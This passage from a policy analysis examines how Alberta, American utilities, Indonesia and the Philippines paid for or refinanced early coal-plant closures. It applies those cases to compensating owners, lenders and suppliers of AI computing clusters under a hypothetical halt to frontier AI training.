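A 2012 federal rule already limited most coal units to about fifty years of operation. Twelve of Alberta's 18 units were due to close or convert before 2030 anyway, according to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*. The province paid only for the other six, which could have run until between 2036 and 2061. It hired Terry Boston, who had run one of North America's largest power grids, to work out how much to pay. He recommended basing the payments on book value, which he called "fully auditable and transparent".

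*Notice of Arbitration and Statement of Claim* (Feldman, Snarr and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the contracts as evidence for a mining company that Alberta did not pay. TransAlta's contract includes the formula, but the book values are blacked out. The table therefore uses a hypothetical unit with a book value of C$1 billion in 2016. Its assumed federal closing date is 2055, the date for Genesee 3, a real unit.

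| Step | Calculation | Result (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Book value in 2016 | | 1,000 |
| Share of the remaining 39 years that falls after 2030 | × 25/39 | 641 |
| Deduction for parts the owner can reuse | × 0.8 | 513 |
| Present value in 2016 at 3% a year | ÷ 1.03¹⁴ | 339 |
| Equal payment in each of 14 years | ÷ 11.3 | 30 |

The second line is the unit's book value at the end of 2030 if its owner depreciated it evenly. The deduction is 20% for the newest, most efficient type of unit and 10% for the rest. The owner would have about C$513 million by 2030 if it saved each payment at 3% interest. The formula does not depend on the price of electricity, so Alberta avoided the forecasts that Germany and RWE argued over.

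The real payments, in millions of Canadian dollars, fit the same arithmetic.

| Company | Yearly payment | Total over 14 years | Present value in 2016 at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Power | 52.4 | 734 | 592 |
| TransAlta | 39.9 | 558 | 450 |
| ATCO | 4.7 | 66 | 53 |

The present values add up to C$1.1 billion, the figure the government used. Capkun (2016), in *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta*, reports that the money came from Alberta's carbon price on industry, so the coal plants paid into the fund that compensated them.

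### Was it too much?

Capital Power's own account suggests that the formula was generous. In the company's *2016 Investor Day* (2016), its finance chief explained that the boilers, turbines and generators would have about 15 years of life left in 2030 and could run on gas with little extra spending. Only the coal-handling and mining equipment had to be written off faster, which would add about C$27 million to depreciation in 2017, while the province would pay C$52.4 million. The company did not expect to write down any plant.

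So the payment was nearly twice the yearly accounting cost. The formula deducted only 10% or 20% for reuse, although most of the equipment was reusable. Boston's letter describes this deduction as an allowance for "the probability some of the components of the assets can be re-used". The deduction looks too small in hindsight, but the owners faced a real risk when they signed, because in 2016 it was still unclear whether federal rules would allow conversion on workable terms.

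Alberta did not think it owed the coal owners anything, and each contract states that the province is "under no legal obligation" to pay. Boston argued for payment because the province needed C$20 billion to C$30 billion of new gas and renewable plants. After consulting 25 investment institutions, Boston concluded that these institutions would hold back if the coal owners got nothing. Bankes (2016), a law professor in Calgary, agreed in *Finally, a Plan (albeit drip-by-drip) to Phase Out Coal* that without the whole package of measures that month, the exit would have been riskier and probably more expensive.

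### Conditions on the money

Capital Power had to spend at least C$1 million a year in Alberta's electricity business and C$70 million in total by 2030. It also had to keep its head office and at least 200 employees in the province. The company told investors that ordinary maintenance would meet the spending condition within two years. Because the company already planned that work, the spending condition gained the province very little, and the province could probably have asked for more.

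Other terms were stronger. The companies gave up the right to sue over the phase-out, including over their mines. If a company breaks the conditions and does not fix the problem within 90 days, its payments stop. If it burns coal after 2030, it must repay everything it has received. That obligation never expires, so a later government that wanted to bring back coal power would have to release the companies from their contracts as well as change the law.

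The companies could also turn the promised payments into immediate cash. Capital Power estimated that investors would pay about C$600 million up front for its payments. TransAlta borrowed against its own through C$344.7 million of bonds, which the payments will have repaid by August 2030, according to the rating agency DBRS.

### Off coal six years early

TransAlta announced in December 2017 that it would convert six older units to gas in 2021 and 2022, a year earlier than planned. In March 2020 its *Annual Information Form* (2020) still gave the end of 2025 as the goal for leaving coal, but its Keephills plant switched to gas in 2021. The province's last coal unit, at Capital Power's Genesee plant, stopped burning coal in June 2024, six and a half years before the deadline.

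Boston expected a converted unit to emit about half as much CO2 as before. Emissions from Alberta's power sector roughly halved between 2015 and the early 2020s, although new wind and solar farms and purpose-built gas plants also contributed.

The payments cannot explain how quickly owners stopped burning coal, because they were the same whether an owner stopped in 2021 or on the last day of 2030. The carbon price did reward stopping earlier, since each year without coal reduced an owner's carbon charges. From 2018, owners paid for a coal unit's emissions above roughly what the best gas plant would emit, about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Suppose a unit emits 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour on coal and 0.55 after conversion to gas. At a carbon price of C$30 a tonne, the charge per megawatt-hour is C$12 higher on coal than on gas, and at C$50 it is C$20 higher.

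In 2016 Capital Power's managers said that at a carbon price of C$30 a tonne they were "almost indifferent" between coal and gas. A further advantage to gas of C$8 per megawatt-hour would be worth about C$22 million a year to a 400-megawatt unit running 7,000 hours. The company estimated that conversion would cost C$25 million to C$50 million, so even at the higher figure it could pay for itself in a little over two years. TransAlta (2022) wrote of its 2019 decisions that its carbon bill would eventually have reached C$405 million a year, more than its free cash flow and ten times the province's yearly payment.

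Cheap gas also mattered, because the savings on carbon charges would not have covered a large rise in fuel costs. TransAlta could bring its conversions forward only after arranging a 120-kilometre pipeline to its plants.

The payments probably did more for the companies' finances and the politics of the deal. TransAlta found it hard to raise money in early 2019 because investors doubted that it could move to gas, and a guaranteed income must have helped. Alberta's voters replaced the government that year, but the contracts stayed in force. Ottawa had also announced a national phase-out by 2030, so the province may have paid C$1.36 billion for a deadline that federal law would have imposed anyway.

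### The mine owner

Westmoreland, an American company, owned all or part of three mines that supplied coal to the power stations beside them. It bought them in 2014 as part of a larger group of Canadian coal operations, paying more than US$320 million and taking on more than US$420 million of liabilities. It had counted on the federal fifty-year rule, which allowed the neighbouring plants to run into the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s. The coal gave too little heat to be worth exporting and the mines had no railway, so they had no other customers if the plants switched to gas.

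Westmoreland asked ministers for compensation. Boston gave it one short meeting and said its problems were outside the mandate. In November 2018 Westmoreland brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which required governments to treat investors from the other member countries no less favourably than their own. It claimed about US$441 million in undiscounted lost revenue and C$42 million for restoring land earlier than planned.

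The claim had some merit. Alberta's payments went only to Albertan companies, two of which also owned stakes in mines and waived claims over them. But the formula counted the book value of power stations, and Westmoreland had none. Feldman and colleagues argue that the two companies with mines received "about one hundred times more" than ATCO, which had no mine, but the two together actually received about 20 times as much. ATCO's share was small at least partly because it owned stakes only in the Sheerness units, which would have lost 30% and 42% of their remaining lives, compared with 64% and 69% for the two newest units.

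No tribunal ever decided whether leaving Westmoreland out was fair. The company borrowed US$700 million in December 2014, according to IISD's *NAFTA tribunal in Westmoreland v. Canada declines jurisdiction*, and went bankrupt in 2018. Its lenders formed a new company, which took over the mines and the claim. The tribunal dismissed the case in January 2022 because the new owner "was not a protected investor at the time of the alleged breaches" (ICSID, *Westmoreland Mining Holdings LLC v Canada*, 2022). The original company then tried again and lost in December 2024 because it had waited too long and no longer held the investment. The tribunal awarded Canada about C$1.5 million for its legal costs and about US$216,000 for the arbitration, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page.

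Westmoreland did better under an ordinary contract than under the treaty. Its agreement over the Genesee mine required Capital Power to repay Westmoreland's spending on equipment, and in 2017 Capital Power paid the remaining C$70 million early.

### Workers and towns

The leaders of 30 Albertan municipalities had warned the premier that the phase-out would eliminate jobs and reduce their tax revenue, The Narwhal reported. Capital Power's contract required it to give C$50,000 a year, about a thousandth of what it received, to the village of Warburg, other nearby communities and its own employees. It had to spend C$2 million on retraining and severance only if it did not convert its plants to gas. The province later set up a C$40 million fund for coal workers and a fund of about C$5 million for towns, which together equal about a thirtieth of what it had promised the power companies.

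Conversion saved some of the power station jobs, though gas units need fewer workers and no miners. It also kept the sites useful. The World Bank's *To Phase Down* (2024) lists data centres among possible new uses for old coal sites, because they already have power lines. TransAlta has since agreed to develop a data centre at Keephills with two investment firms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TransAlta signs Alberta data centre deal with CPP Investments and Brookfield* (2026).

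### Book value and the example cluster

The example cluster has a book value of $6 billion and debts of $5 billion, and it would be worth $5.20 billion if its owner moved it to inference. A government that compensated the owner for lost book value would therefore owe $0.80 billion, less than a third of the forgone profit.

Alberta's formula would give a very different answer, a payment of $4.80 billion. The owner would lose all three remaining years of training, so the formula would deduct nothing for time and 20% for reuse. The owner would then have $10 billion in cash and future income, compared with the $7.80 billion it expected from training. The reuse deduction would have to be about 87% to leave the owner with only its book value. A government that copied Alberta would need to estimate the income from inference first, which requires some of the forecasting that book value was supposed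 to avoid.

The owner also influences the book value by choosing the depreciation period. If it had depreciated the cluster over six years instead of five, $6.67 billion would remain on the books and the payment would rise to $1.47 billion. If it had used four years, $5 billion would remain and the owner would get nothing. Auditors limit this choice, but nobody knows how long AI chips stay useful, so the owner could defend either period. A government could set one schedule for everyone.

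Book value weakens the incentive to build clusters in the hope of compensation, but it does not remove it. The investor in a new $10 billion cluster, who saw a 60% chance of a halt, would not build without compensation. If the government guarantees book value, the cluster is worth

0.4 × 12.14 + 0.6 × 10 = $10.86 billion,

so the investor builds after all. It can lose nothing and may gain $2.14 billion.

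Gas conversion worked partly because the owners kept selling the same product. Converting a coal unit to gas did not increase the supply of electricity, so it did not push the price down. But converted clusters would lower the price of inference by adding supply. The table shows the effect, in billions of dollars, if many clusters convert together and rental income stays lower for all three years.

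| Fall in rental income | Value of the cluster | Lost book value | Lenders' loss if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.68 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 4.16 | 1.84 | 0.84 |

A payment of $0.80 billion, fixed before the conversions, would still cover the lenders after a 10% fall, but only if the money reached them. Alberta's contracts allowed the owners to pledge the payments to lenders but did not require it, and Capital Power cited the money as support for a growing dividend. A government worried about the financial system could pay the lenders first. It would also have to pay within the cluster's three remaining years, rather than over fourteen years as Alberta did.

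If only frontier training stopped, few AI suppliers would be as badly placed as Westmoreland, because inference also needs chips, buildings and electricity. The exposed suppliers would be those that sell only to frontier training, such as makers of the fastest links between chips or firms that prepare training data. A full shutdown would expose many more, including power plants built for a single data centre. Exposed suppliers could ask for a contract like Westmoreland's at Genesee, in which the customer repays their investment if it stops buying. Lenders also face a risk, because the Westmoreland award suggests that a creditor that seizes a cluster after a halt may not inherit the right to claim compensation for it.

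### Could the clusters go back to training?

An Albertan plant owner that wanted to burn coal again would have to refit the boilers and reopen a mine, and people would see the coal arriving. The owner of an AI cluster that had moved to inference could probably return to training within days, mostly by changing the software, because the flexibility that makes the move cheap also makes it easy to reverse.

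Alberta's penalty would not be enough to stop this. If the owner of the example cluster took $0.80 billion for converting and went back to training at once, it would gain $2.60 billion and have to repay $0.80 billion. To deter this, the penalty would need to exceed $2.60 billion divided by the chance of getting caught. At a 50% chance, it would need to exceed $5.20 billion, which is what the converted cluster is worth, so an owner with no other assets could not pay it.

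Governments could make the conversion physical by having owners remove the fast links between groups of chips, which large training runs need much more than inference does. An owner that had sold the links would need time and money to return to training, and inspectors might notice it buying replacements. The cluster would also lose some value, because running the largest models for customers can require fast links too. If removing them cut the cluster's inference income by 5%, its value would fall to $4.94 billion, and lenders would lose $0.06 billion even if the price of inference held.

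## Closing coal plants early by refinancing them

Alberta's payments to coal owners cost the public C$1.36 billion. Refinancing is meant to close plants with much less public money. Investors in a coal plant expect a yearly return until they have their money back. If someone replaces their capital with money that requires a lower return, more of the plant's income goes towards repayment, and the plant can close sooner. Suppose a plant has $100 million left to repay and earns $15 million a year after running costs. Repayment takes about eleven and a half years if investors require 10% a year, and about eight if they require 4%.

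Investors, however, accept a 4% return instead of 10% only if someone else takes the risk or pays a subsidy. In the United States, electricity customers take the risk. In Indonesia, the Asian Development Bank (ADB), owned by its member countries, offered a subsidised loan to close the Cirebon-1 coal plant early. The Indonesian government abandoned the plan after three years of talks.

### Bonds that electricity customers repay

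In many American states one utility supplies a whole area, and a regulator sets its prices. Those prices let the utility recover the book value of its plants over time and earn a return on the value not yet recovered. If a plant closes early, some of its book value is still unrecovered. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US regulators juggle stranded cost recovery, abatement strategies* describes three remedies. The regulator can speed up depreciation before the plant closes, let the utility keep charging for it afterwards, or let the utility sell bonds to cover the unrecovered sum (securitisation). As Benn and colleagues point out, a regulator can also refuse any recovery, leaving shareholders with the loss.

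Wisconsin Electric closed its Pleasant Prairie coal plant in 2018, before customers had finished paying for the equipment that cleaned its exhaust gases. To refinance the unpaid cost, a company set up by the utility sold $118.8 million of bonds at 1.578% interest in May 2021. Customers repay the bonds through a charge on their bills, which should end by late 2035. Spread over fifteen equal yearly payments, the debt costs them about $9.0 million a year. If the utility had earned a 7.5% return on the same sum, they would have paid about $13.5 million a year. The difference is worth roughly $40 million in present value, a third of the amount borrowed.

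The actual saving depends on the utility's permitted return, the repayment schedule and interest rates when the utility sells the bonds. Rates were unusually low in 2021. At 5%, the saving would have been about $18 million.

Investors in these bonds are lending against a plant that no longer runs, so they need to be sure the charge will be collected. A later regulator might cut it to please voters, customers might switch suppliers or generate their own power, or the utility might go bankrupt and its other creditors might claim the money. State laws therefore usually make the right to collect the charge a form of property, which the utility sells to a separate company whose assets the utility's creditors cannot claim. Everyone connected to the local grid has to pay, the charge rises if electricity sales fall short, and the state promises not to interfere. Investors accept such a low rate because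 customers then carry nearly all the risk.

The utility gets its money back at once but gives up the future profit on the plant. It may still welcome the deal, because it can invest the cash in new power stations and earn its full return on those.

It is fair to ask whether customers should pay for a closed plant at all. Utilities argue that they built in good faith, often with the regulator's approval. S&P Global Market Intelligence notes that American policymakers largely accepted this argument when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s and early 2000s. Benn and colleagues warn that recovering costs this way can encourage bad investments, much as payments for forgone profit do. Owners of unregulated plants cannot use this method because nobody is obliged to buy from them.

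### The plan for Cirebon-1

Cirebon-1 is a 660-megawatt plant in West Java that opened in 2012. Japanese, Korean and Indonesian companies own it through Cirebon Electric Power, which sells the plant's output to PLN, Indonesia's state electricity company, under a thirty-year contract. In November 2022 the Asian Development Bank (ADB), PLN, the owners and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund agreed to explore closing it early. The ADB expected to lend on condition that the owners and PLN shortened the contract, according to Eco-Business' *ADB, Indonesia partners sign MOU on retirement of first coal power plant*.

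The bank called this approach the Energy Transition Mechanism. *Decarbonizing Power Generation* (Baño Leal 2022) illustrates it with a ten-year loan of $300 million, about a quarter of it on concessional (below-market) terms. The project company uses the loan to pay off its existing lenders and pays the rest to the owners as a special dividend. The owners keep running the plant, repay the new loan from its income, and close the plant about seven years early while earning the return they had expected.

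A hypothetical coal plant owes $200 million at 7.5% and pays its lenders $29.1 million a year for ten years. A new lender willing to accept 4% could lend $236 million against the same payments, which would repay the old debt and leave $36 million for the owners. If the owners require a 12% return and the plant has twenty years left, that $36 million would make up for closing it seven years early and losing about $35 million in each of those years, because income that far off is worth little today to an investor who wants 12%.

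The new lender bears the $36 million cost, because it could have earned 7.5% elsewhere. In the ADB's plan, the governments that supplied the low-interest money would have borne much of that cost. The gap between market and concessional rates also has to be large enough for refinancing to work. The Payne Institute's *ETMs Progress and Appear to Evolve* pointed out in December 2022 that rising interest rates had probably narrowed that gap.

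Under the American bonds, Wisconsin's customers go on paying after Pleasant Prairie has closed. The ADB's loan would instead have relied on Cirebon-1's own earnings, so the plant would have had to keep burning coal to pay for its retirement.

In December 2023 the parties signed a non-binding agreement to end the contract in December 2035 instead of July 2042, according to the International Climate Initiative's *Energy Transition Mechanism Partnership Trust Fund*. The Early Warning System's *Indonesia : Cirebon Energy Transition Mechanism Pilot Project* reports the ADB's description of the terms. The ADB would lend $125 million of the project's $325 million cost. The owners would neither gain nor lose in present value, and they would have to stop burning coal when the contract ended unless they captured the emissions.

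The ADB missed its 2024 target for a final deal, as The Jakarta Post's *ADB moves back funding timeline for first coal plant shutdown* (2024) reported. TXF's *Cirebon-1 ETM financing to sign in Q2 with tight pricing* (2025) reported that the parties expected to sign the Cirebon-1 financing by mid-2025, but they did not.

### Why Indonesia dropped it

On 5 December 2025 Airlangga Hartarto, the chief economics minister, confirmed that the government had cancelled the plan to retire Cirebon-1 early (Purba, 2025, *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted*). Reuters was more cautious that day, writing that Indonesia was "unlikely to move forward" (Kontan, 2025, *Indonesia Backpedals on Retiring Cirebon Coal Power Plant Early*). Airlangga said the plan was cancelled because Cirebon-1 has many years left and is cleaner than older plants. He said the government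 would use the ADB's money at an older plant instead.

Cost seems to have mattered more. Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case* (2026) and Purba give very different cost estimates, partly because they measure different things.

| What the money would cover | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Refinancing the plant | $325 million |
| Solar, wind and batteries in the original plan | Nearly $200 million |
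| Replacing the plant with renewable energy, largely subsidies (finance ministry) | Up to $1.3 billion |
| Penalties for ending the contract five years early (PLN) | $3.8 billion |
| Solar panels and batteries to replace the plant (PLN) | About $8.2 billion, possibly including the penalties |

PLN's figures look too high. Penalties of $3.8 billion over five years come to about $130 for every megawatt-hour the plant could produce at full output, far more than a coal plant normally earns in profit. PLN was presumably counting what it would owe if it broke the contract, but the ADB's plan depended on the owners agreeing to shorten it.

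The solar estimate assumes at least 3,600 megawatts of panels. At a typical tropical output of about 17% of capacity, they would produce roughly 610 megawatts on average, close to what Cirebon-1 would generate running nonstop. Java doesn't need that much replacement power. IEEFA, an energy finance think tank, describes the Java-Bali grid as oversupplied, with coal plants running less and less while PLN makes fixed payments under long contracts. If Cirebon-1 closed, PLN could take more power from plants it is already paying for, but many of those also burn coal, which would reduce the CO2 saving.

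Still, PLN had a legitimate complaint, because the refinancing protected the owners and repaid their lenders while nobody had guaranteed to cover PLN's costs after 2035. In IFR's *Indonesia makes energy transition U-turn* (2025), one banker said it had been apparent for a couple of years that the plan would not work, because it had to pay for new renewable plants as well as a return to the coal plant's investors. Another said green investors were reluctant to join because some of their money would repay coal debt.

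In 2022, a group of mostly rich countries promised Indonesia $20 billion for its energy transition, but by December 2025 it had received only about $3 billion. Tata Mustasya, who runs the Indonesian non-profit SUSTAIN, told Mongabay that Indonesia was waiting for foreign money while the donors waited for Indonesia to contribute. The Institute for Essential Services Reform, a Jakarta think tank, estimates that the benefits of retiring coal early are up to four times the costs when health and pollution are included. The estimate may well be right, but the benefits go mostly to people who breathe the air and to the public health system, while PLN would have had to pay.

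Cirebon-1's contract guaranteed a buyer, which made the plant's income safe enough to borrow against but also gave the owners a strong claim to compensation. The World Bank found the same problem in other developing countries, where governments signed long contracts to attract investors and now face termination fees if they want plants to close. Tata proposes that the government tax carbon first, which would make coal plants less valuable and therefore cheaper to retire.

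Eco-Business' *New report identifies real barriers to coal retirement in Indonesia* names divided authority and "audit risk" as obstacles besides money. The latter presumably means that officials fear auditors will treat a payment for early closure as a loss to the state. *ADB ETM Pilot Withdrawn*, by the campaign group NGO Forum on ADB, calls the cancellation a setback for early coal retirement but faults the scheme's design, arguing that it used public money to refinance companies that were still expanding coal. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia’s coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (2026) gives this argument some support, reporting that a second, larger coal plant at Cirebon began operating in 2023.

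In August 2026 Indonesia's energy ministry had listed 15 high-emission plants for possible early retirement, but it wanted to evaluate replacement power before closing any, according to Antara News' *RI phasing out coal plants to ensure industrial stability* (2026). Choosing which plants to retire is difficult because a very old plant would close soon anyway, so paying to retire it avoids little CO2, while retiring a young one means compensating its owner for decades of lost profit. In November the ADB approved another $500 million for Indonesian energy reforms, as Xinhua's *Indonesia secures ADB support for industrial decarbonization, green investment* (2026) reported. That money supports policies on industry, minerals and carbon markets as well as power.

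### The Philippine deal that closed

One coal plant in the region has been refinanced to close early, though it has not closed yet. In November 2022 the Philippine company ACEN sold the 246-megawatt plant to a new company that must retire it by 2040, about fifteen years before the end of its technical life. Two banks lent 13.7 billion pesos, and a government pension fund, an insurer and another investor put in 3.7 billion. ACEN received 7.2 billion pesos from the deal to invest in renewable energy. The deal used no concessional money from development banks, according to the Payne Institute.

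The long horizon must have made this easier, because the new owners can run the plant for eighteen years and need very little compensation for the years after that. ACEN has since explored closing it by 2030 instead, funded by the sale of carbon credits, which suggests that cheap debt alone would not pay for a quick closure. Until the plant stops burning coal, the deal is better evidence that investors will fund a promised closure than that the closure will happen.

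### Why short-lived chips gain so little

A lower interest rate is worth most to an owner whose income continues far into the future. The table gives the present value of $1 a year received over different periods.

| Years of income left | At 7.5% | At 4% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.60 | $2.78 | 7% |
| 5 | $4.05 | $4.45 | 10% |
| 15 | $8.83 | $11.12 | 26% |
| 30 | $11.81 | $17.29 | 46% |

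Refinancing can save much more on a long loan than on a short one because interest makes up more of what the borrower pays. At 7.5%, with equal yearly payments, interest is 13% of the total paid over three years and 41% over fifteen.

If the example cluster runs inference, cutting the rate from 7.5% to 4% raises its present value from $5.20 billion to $5.55 billion. That $0.35 billion gain covers about an eighth of the $2.60 billion in profit the owner loses when frontier training stops. Even an interest-free loan would raise the cluster's value only to $6 billion, which is also its book value.

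Refinancing does more for the lenders. If the debt is refinanced at 4%, the cluster's inference income can fall by 10% before it no longer covers the debt, compared with 4% without refinancing. That margin would help if many clusters moved to inference together, but it would not cover the 30% price fall assumed earlier for a disorderly switch. If the cluster has to shut down, it has no income to refinance against.

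Speed is another problem. The Cirebon-1 talks lasted three years, and the cluster's chips would have worn out in that time. A government that wanted to refinance clusters would need a standard loan ready before it announced a limit.

### Finding someone to charge

AI companies have no captive customers. If a developer added a charge to its prices to repay the cost of idle chips, its customers could move to a rival without the charge. The American method would therefore need a law putting the same charge on every seller of AI services in the countries that agreed to the limit.

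Fifteen-year bonds at 4% could cover the $0.80 billion of book value that the example cluster loses when it moves to inference. Repaying them through a charge on customers would take about $72 million a year, less than 4% of the cluster's inference income. But the cluster will be gone after three years, so for the other twelve the charge would fall on people using newer machines. Some would avoid it by running a freely available model on their own chips or by buying from a country outside the agreement. If investors doubted that enough customers would still be paying in year fifteen, they would demand a higher interest rate. A three-year charge would be easier to enforce, but it would save little interest and would take about $290 million a year, or 14% of the cluster's income.

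### Buildings and power connections

Data centre buildings suit refinancing better, since they last for decades. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a building and its power connection and rents them out for $225 million a year for fifteen years. Discounted at 7.5%, the rent is worth $1.99 billion. A training limit then bankrupts the tenant, an AI start-up, and the next tenant will pay only $180 million a year. The rent is now worth $1.59 billion, so a lender owed $1.8 billion would lose about $0.2 billion if it had to sell. Discounted at 4%, the lower rent is worth $2.00 billion, which would cover the loan.

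Cutting a loan's interest rate from 7.5% to 4% can make up for losing about a fifth of the rent over fifteen years, compared with only 6% of the income over three years. But if 7.5% is a fair rate for the risk, a public bank that lends $2 billion at 4% for fifteen years gives away about $0.4 billion. Governments would have little reason to do this where a hyperscaler is still bound by its lease, as at Meta's Hyperion data centre. Refinancing would also help less there because Hyperion's bonds pay 6.58%. Cutting that rate to 4% would add 19% to the value of fifteen years' rent, compared with 26% from a starting rate of 7.5%.

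A public loan could also carry conditions. Baño Leal describes a version of the ADB's scheme in which the bank lends to a utility with many plants and charges penalty interest, or demands repayment, if the utility misses its closure targets. Similarly, a government could lend against a data centre on condition that nobody used it for frontier training. The interest penalty alone would be far too weak. Raising the rate on a $2 billion loan from 4% to 7.5% costs the owner $70 million a year, while the example cluster earns $1 billion a year more from training than from inference. The right to demand the full $2 billion at once would be a stronger deterrent, at least for an owner that could not easily borrow elsewhere.

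Power lines and substations are the AI industry's assets most like American coal plants, because regulated utilities with captive customers own many of them. S&P Global Market Intelligence notes that the risk of stranded costs has spread from power stations to local electricity networks. If a utility built a substation for a data centre that then closed, its regulator could let it recover the cost by selling bonds and repaying them through a charge on all customers' bills. A halt to frontier training would rarely lead to this, since inference needs the same electricity, but a shutdown could. Households would then pay for equipment built for one customer, unless the regulator had made the data centre's owner pay for the connection, or guarantee its cost, before construction began.

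## What the cases share, where compute differs, and how a wind-down might be arranged

The table compares the five ways governments have tried to close coal plants early. The amounts are only a rough guide to cost, because part of the lignite money is for restoring mines and most of the Indonesian sum was for repaying old debt.

| Method | Age of the plants | Notice | Payment and its basis | Who paid | Result |
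|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with lignite owners (Germany) | 8 to 52 years in 2020 | Months to 18 years | Up to €4.35 billion for forgone profit, mine restoration and workers | The German government | Six RWE units closed by 2022; most of the rest due by 2030 (RWE) and 2038 (LEAG) |
| Auctions (Germany) | From 5 years | As little as a month | €0.7 billion to €0.8 billion, set by owners' bids | The German government | 10.7 gigawatts bought; some plants returned during the gas crisis |
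| Ban with a transition period (Netherlands) | 3 to 26 years in 2019 | 12 days to 10 years | Nothing for most owners; €52.5 million for Hemweg | The Dutch state, for Hemweg | Coal banned at two plants, and at three more from 2030 |
| Payments based on book value (Alberta) | About 5 to 30 years in 2016 | 15 years | C$1.36 billion | Industry, through the carbon price | Last coal unit converted in 2024 |
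| Refinancing (Cirebon-1, Indonesia) | 10 years in 2022 | 12 years, as planned | $325 million, meant to leave the owners no worse off | Subsidised lenders and the plant's own income | Government cancelled the plan |

In the four cases that worked, the government could have closed the plants by law. Indonesia could not have done so cheaply, because its state electricity company had promised to buy Cirebon-1's power until 2042. Indonesia is also poorer than the others and was waiting for foreign money, so the contract may not be the only reason its case turned out differently.

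Younger plants usually got better terms. The newest Dutch plants had ten years' notice, Alberta paid only for the six units with the most years left, and RWE's newest units are among its last to close. Moorburg was an exception because its owner accepted a low price for a five-year-old plant that was losing money. Most AI chips in use are probably less than five years old and many earn good money, so their owners would ask for the best terms that coal owners got.

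### What governments have promised

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, looked at every country with a dated pledge to end coal power. They found 43 such pledges and 24 countries with compensation policies. All of those 24 except South Africa had a dated pledge. They counted public money that governments had promised to workers, companies, regions or other countries because of a coal exit. Where they found only a range, they used its midpoint. They left out the RWE and Uniper claims in the Netherlands because the courts had rejected them.

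They could quantify the promises in 21 countries, which totaled $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion). Germany ($66 billion), Indonesia ($55 billion), Vietnam ($43 billion), Poland ($15 billion) and South Korea ($12 billion) accounted for most of it.

Much of this money may never arrive. About $107 billion belongs to partnerships in which rich countries support Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, and donors had committed only $25 billion of that. The rest is counted on the assumption that donors keep paying until Indonesia and Vietnam have left coal. Without that assumption, the overall total is about $127 billion.

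Coal owners get a fairly small share of the money. Of the $102 billion outside the partnerships, about $66 billion goes to coal regions, $23 billion to companies that own plants and mines, $14 billion to renewable energy and other low-carbon projects, and $6 billion to unemployment benefits and retraining. These figures add up to $109 billion, so some money is presumably counted under two headings. Germany's lignite settlement, the largest in the table above, is less than a tenth of what the country promised in total.

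Nacke and colleagues then estimated what similar policies would cost in China and India, which have the two largest coal fleets and have not pledged to end coal power. Governments had promised an average of $37.50 per tonne of CO2 avoided by closing plants before their usual retirement age, which is within the range of EU carbon prices over the previous five years. At this rate, compensation in China and India would cost $2.4 trillion for a coal phase-out in line with 2°C of warming and $3.2 trillion for 1.5°C. The annual cost would roughly equal all the world's development aid ($176 billion in 2021).

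The average combines very different rates. Indonesia and Vietnam would receive $98 billion for avoiding 1.1 billion tonnes, or about $89 a tonne, while the other countries have promised about $22 a tonne. At these rates, the 2°C exit in China and India would cost between $1.4 trillion and $5.7 trillion. Nacke and colleagues' range is almost as wide, at $1.9 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

They conclude that compensation is essential for a large, rapid phase-out. Every country with at least 20 gigawatts of coal power and an ambitious pledge has promised compensation, while the 20 countries that pledged without it have small fleets. This pattern is suggestive, but the first group has only a handful of countries, and a government willing to spend money is also more likely to promise an early exit. South Korea is in the first group, but its whole $12 billion goes to low-carbon projects, with none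 paid to owners for closures.

### Where compute differs

AI compute is a much larger industry than coal power was when governments began to close it. Germany settled with the owners of about 90% of its lignite capacity for €4.35 billion. Public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, and seven companies have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. A training limit would put only part of this money at risk, so it is better to compare potential losses than total debt.

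Suppose a limit affects twenty new clusters like the example cluster. Together they cost $200 billion, about a quarter of the AI capital spending expected in 2026. Over five years, each would earn $3 billion a year from training or $2 billion a year from inference. The table shows what the owners would lose if the limit came without notice, in billions of dollars.

| | Lost book value | Forgone profit |
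|---|---|---|
| All move to inference | 38 | 81 |
| All shut down | 200 | 243 |

Even the smallest of these losses is more than seven times the lignite settlement. Nacke and colleagues found that no country spends more than 0.1% of its GDP a year from its own budget on coal compensation. For the United States, that would be roughly $30 billion a year. At that rate, it could cover the book value lost by moving the chips to inference in a little over a year. Covering the loss from a shutdown would take almost seven years, by which time the chips would be worthless even without a shutdown.

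Coal was also shrinking when governments closed the plants, so investors already expected little growth from it. AI share prices depend on growth that has not happened yet. Even after the autumn fall, the Bank of England thought valuations looked high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies making the AI profits investors expect, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report.

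No closure payment would cover a loss of expected growth. Suppose a developer owns chips with a book value of $100 billion and its shares are worth $1 trillion. If a halt convinces investors that the business is worth 30% less, shareholders lose $300 billion. If a government paid the full book value of the chips and let the developer keep them, it would cover only a third of that loss.

Such losses could hurt people who own no AI shares. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh warned in November that lower expected returns on AI could bring down share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Warsh was talking about disappointing profits, but a halt to frontier training would lower expected returns too. The German and Dutch governments did not have to worry about such effects when they closed coal plants.

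A halt could also cut off funding for young companies. Fed governor Michael Barr said large cloud companies and chipmakers have put more than $100 billion into model developers and cloud start-ups through circular financing, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He said these stakes are small for the investors but essential for the recipients. A chipmaker would have less reason to fund a developer that can no longer train large models. Some start-ups could therefore fail even if their chips were well suited to inference.

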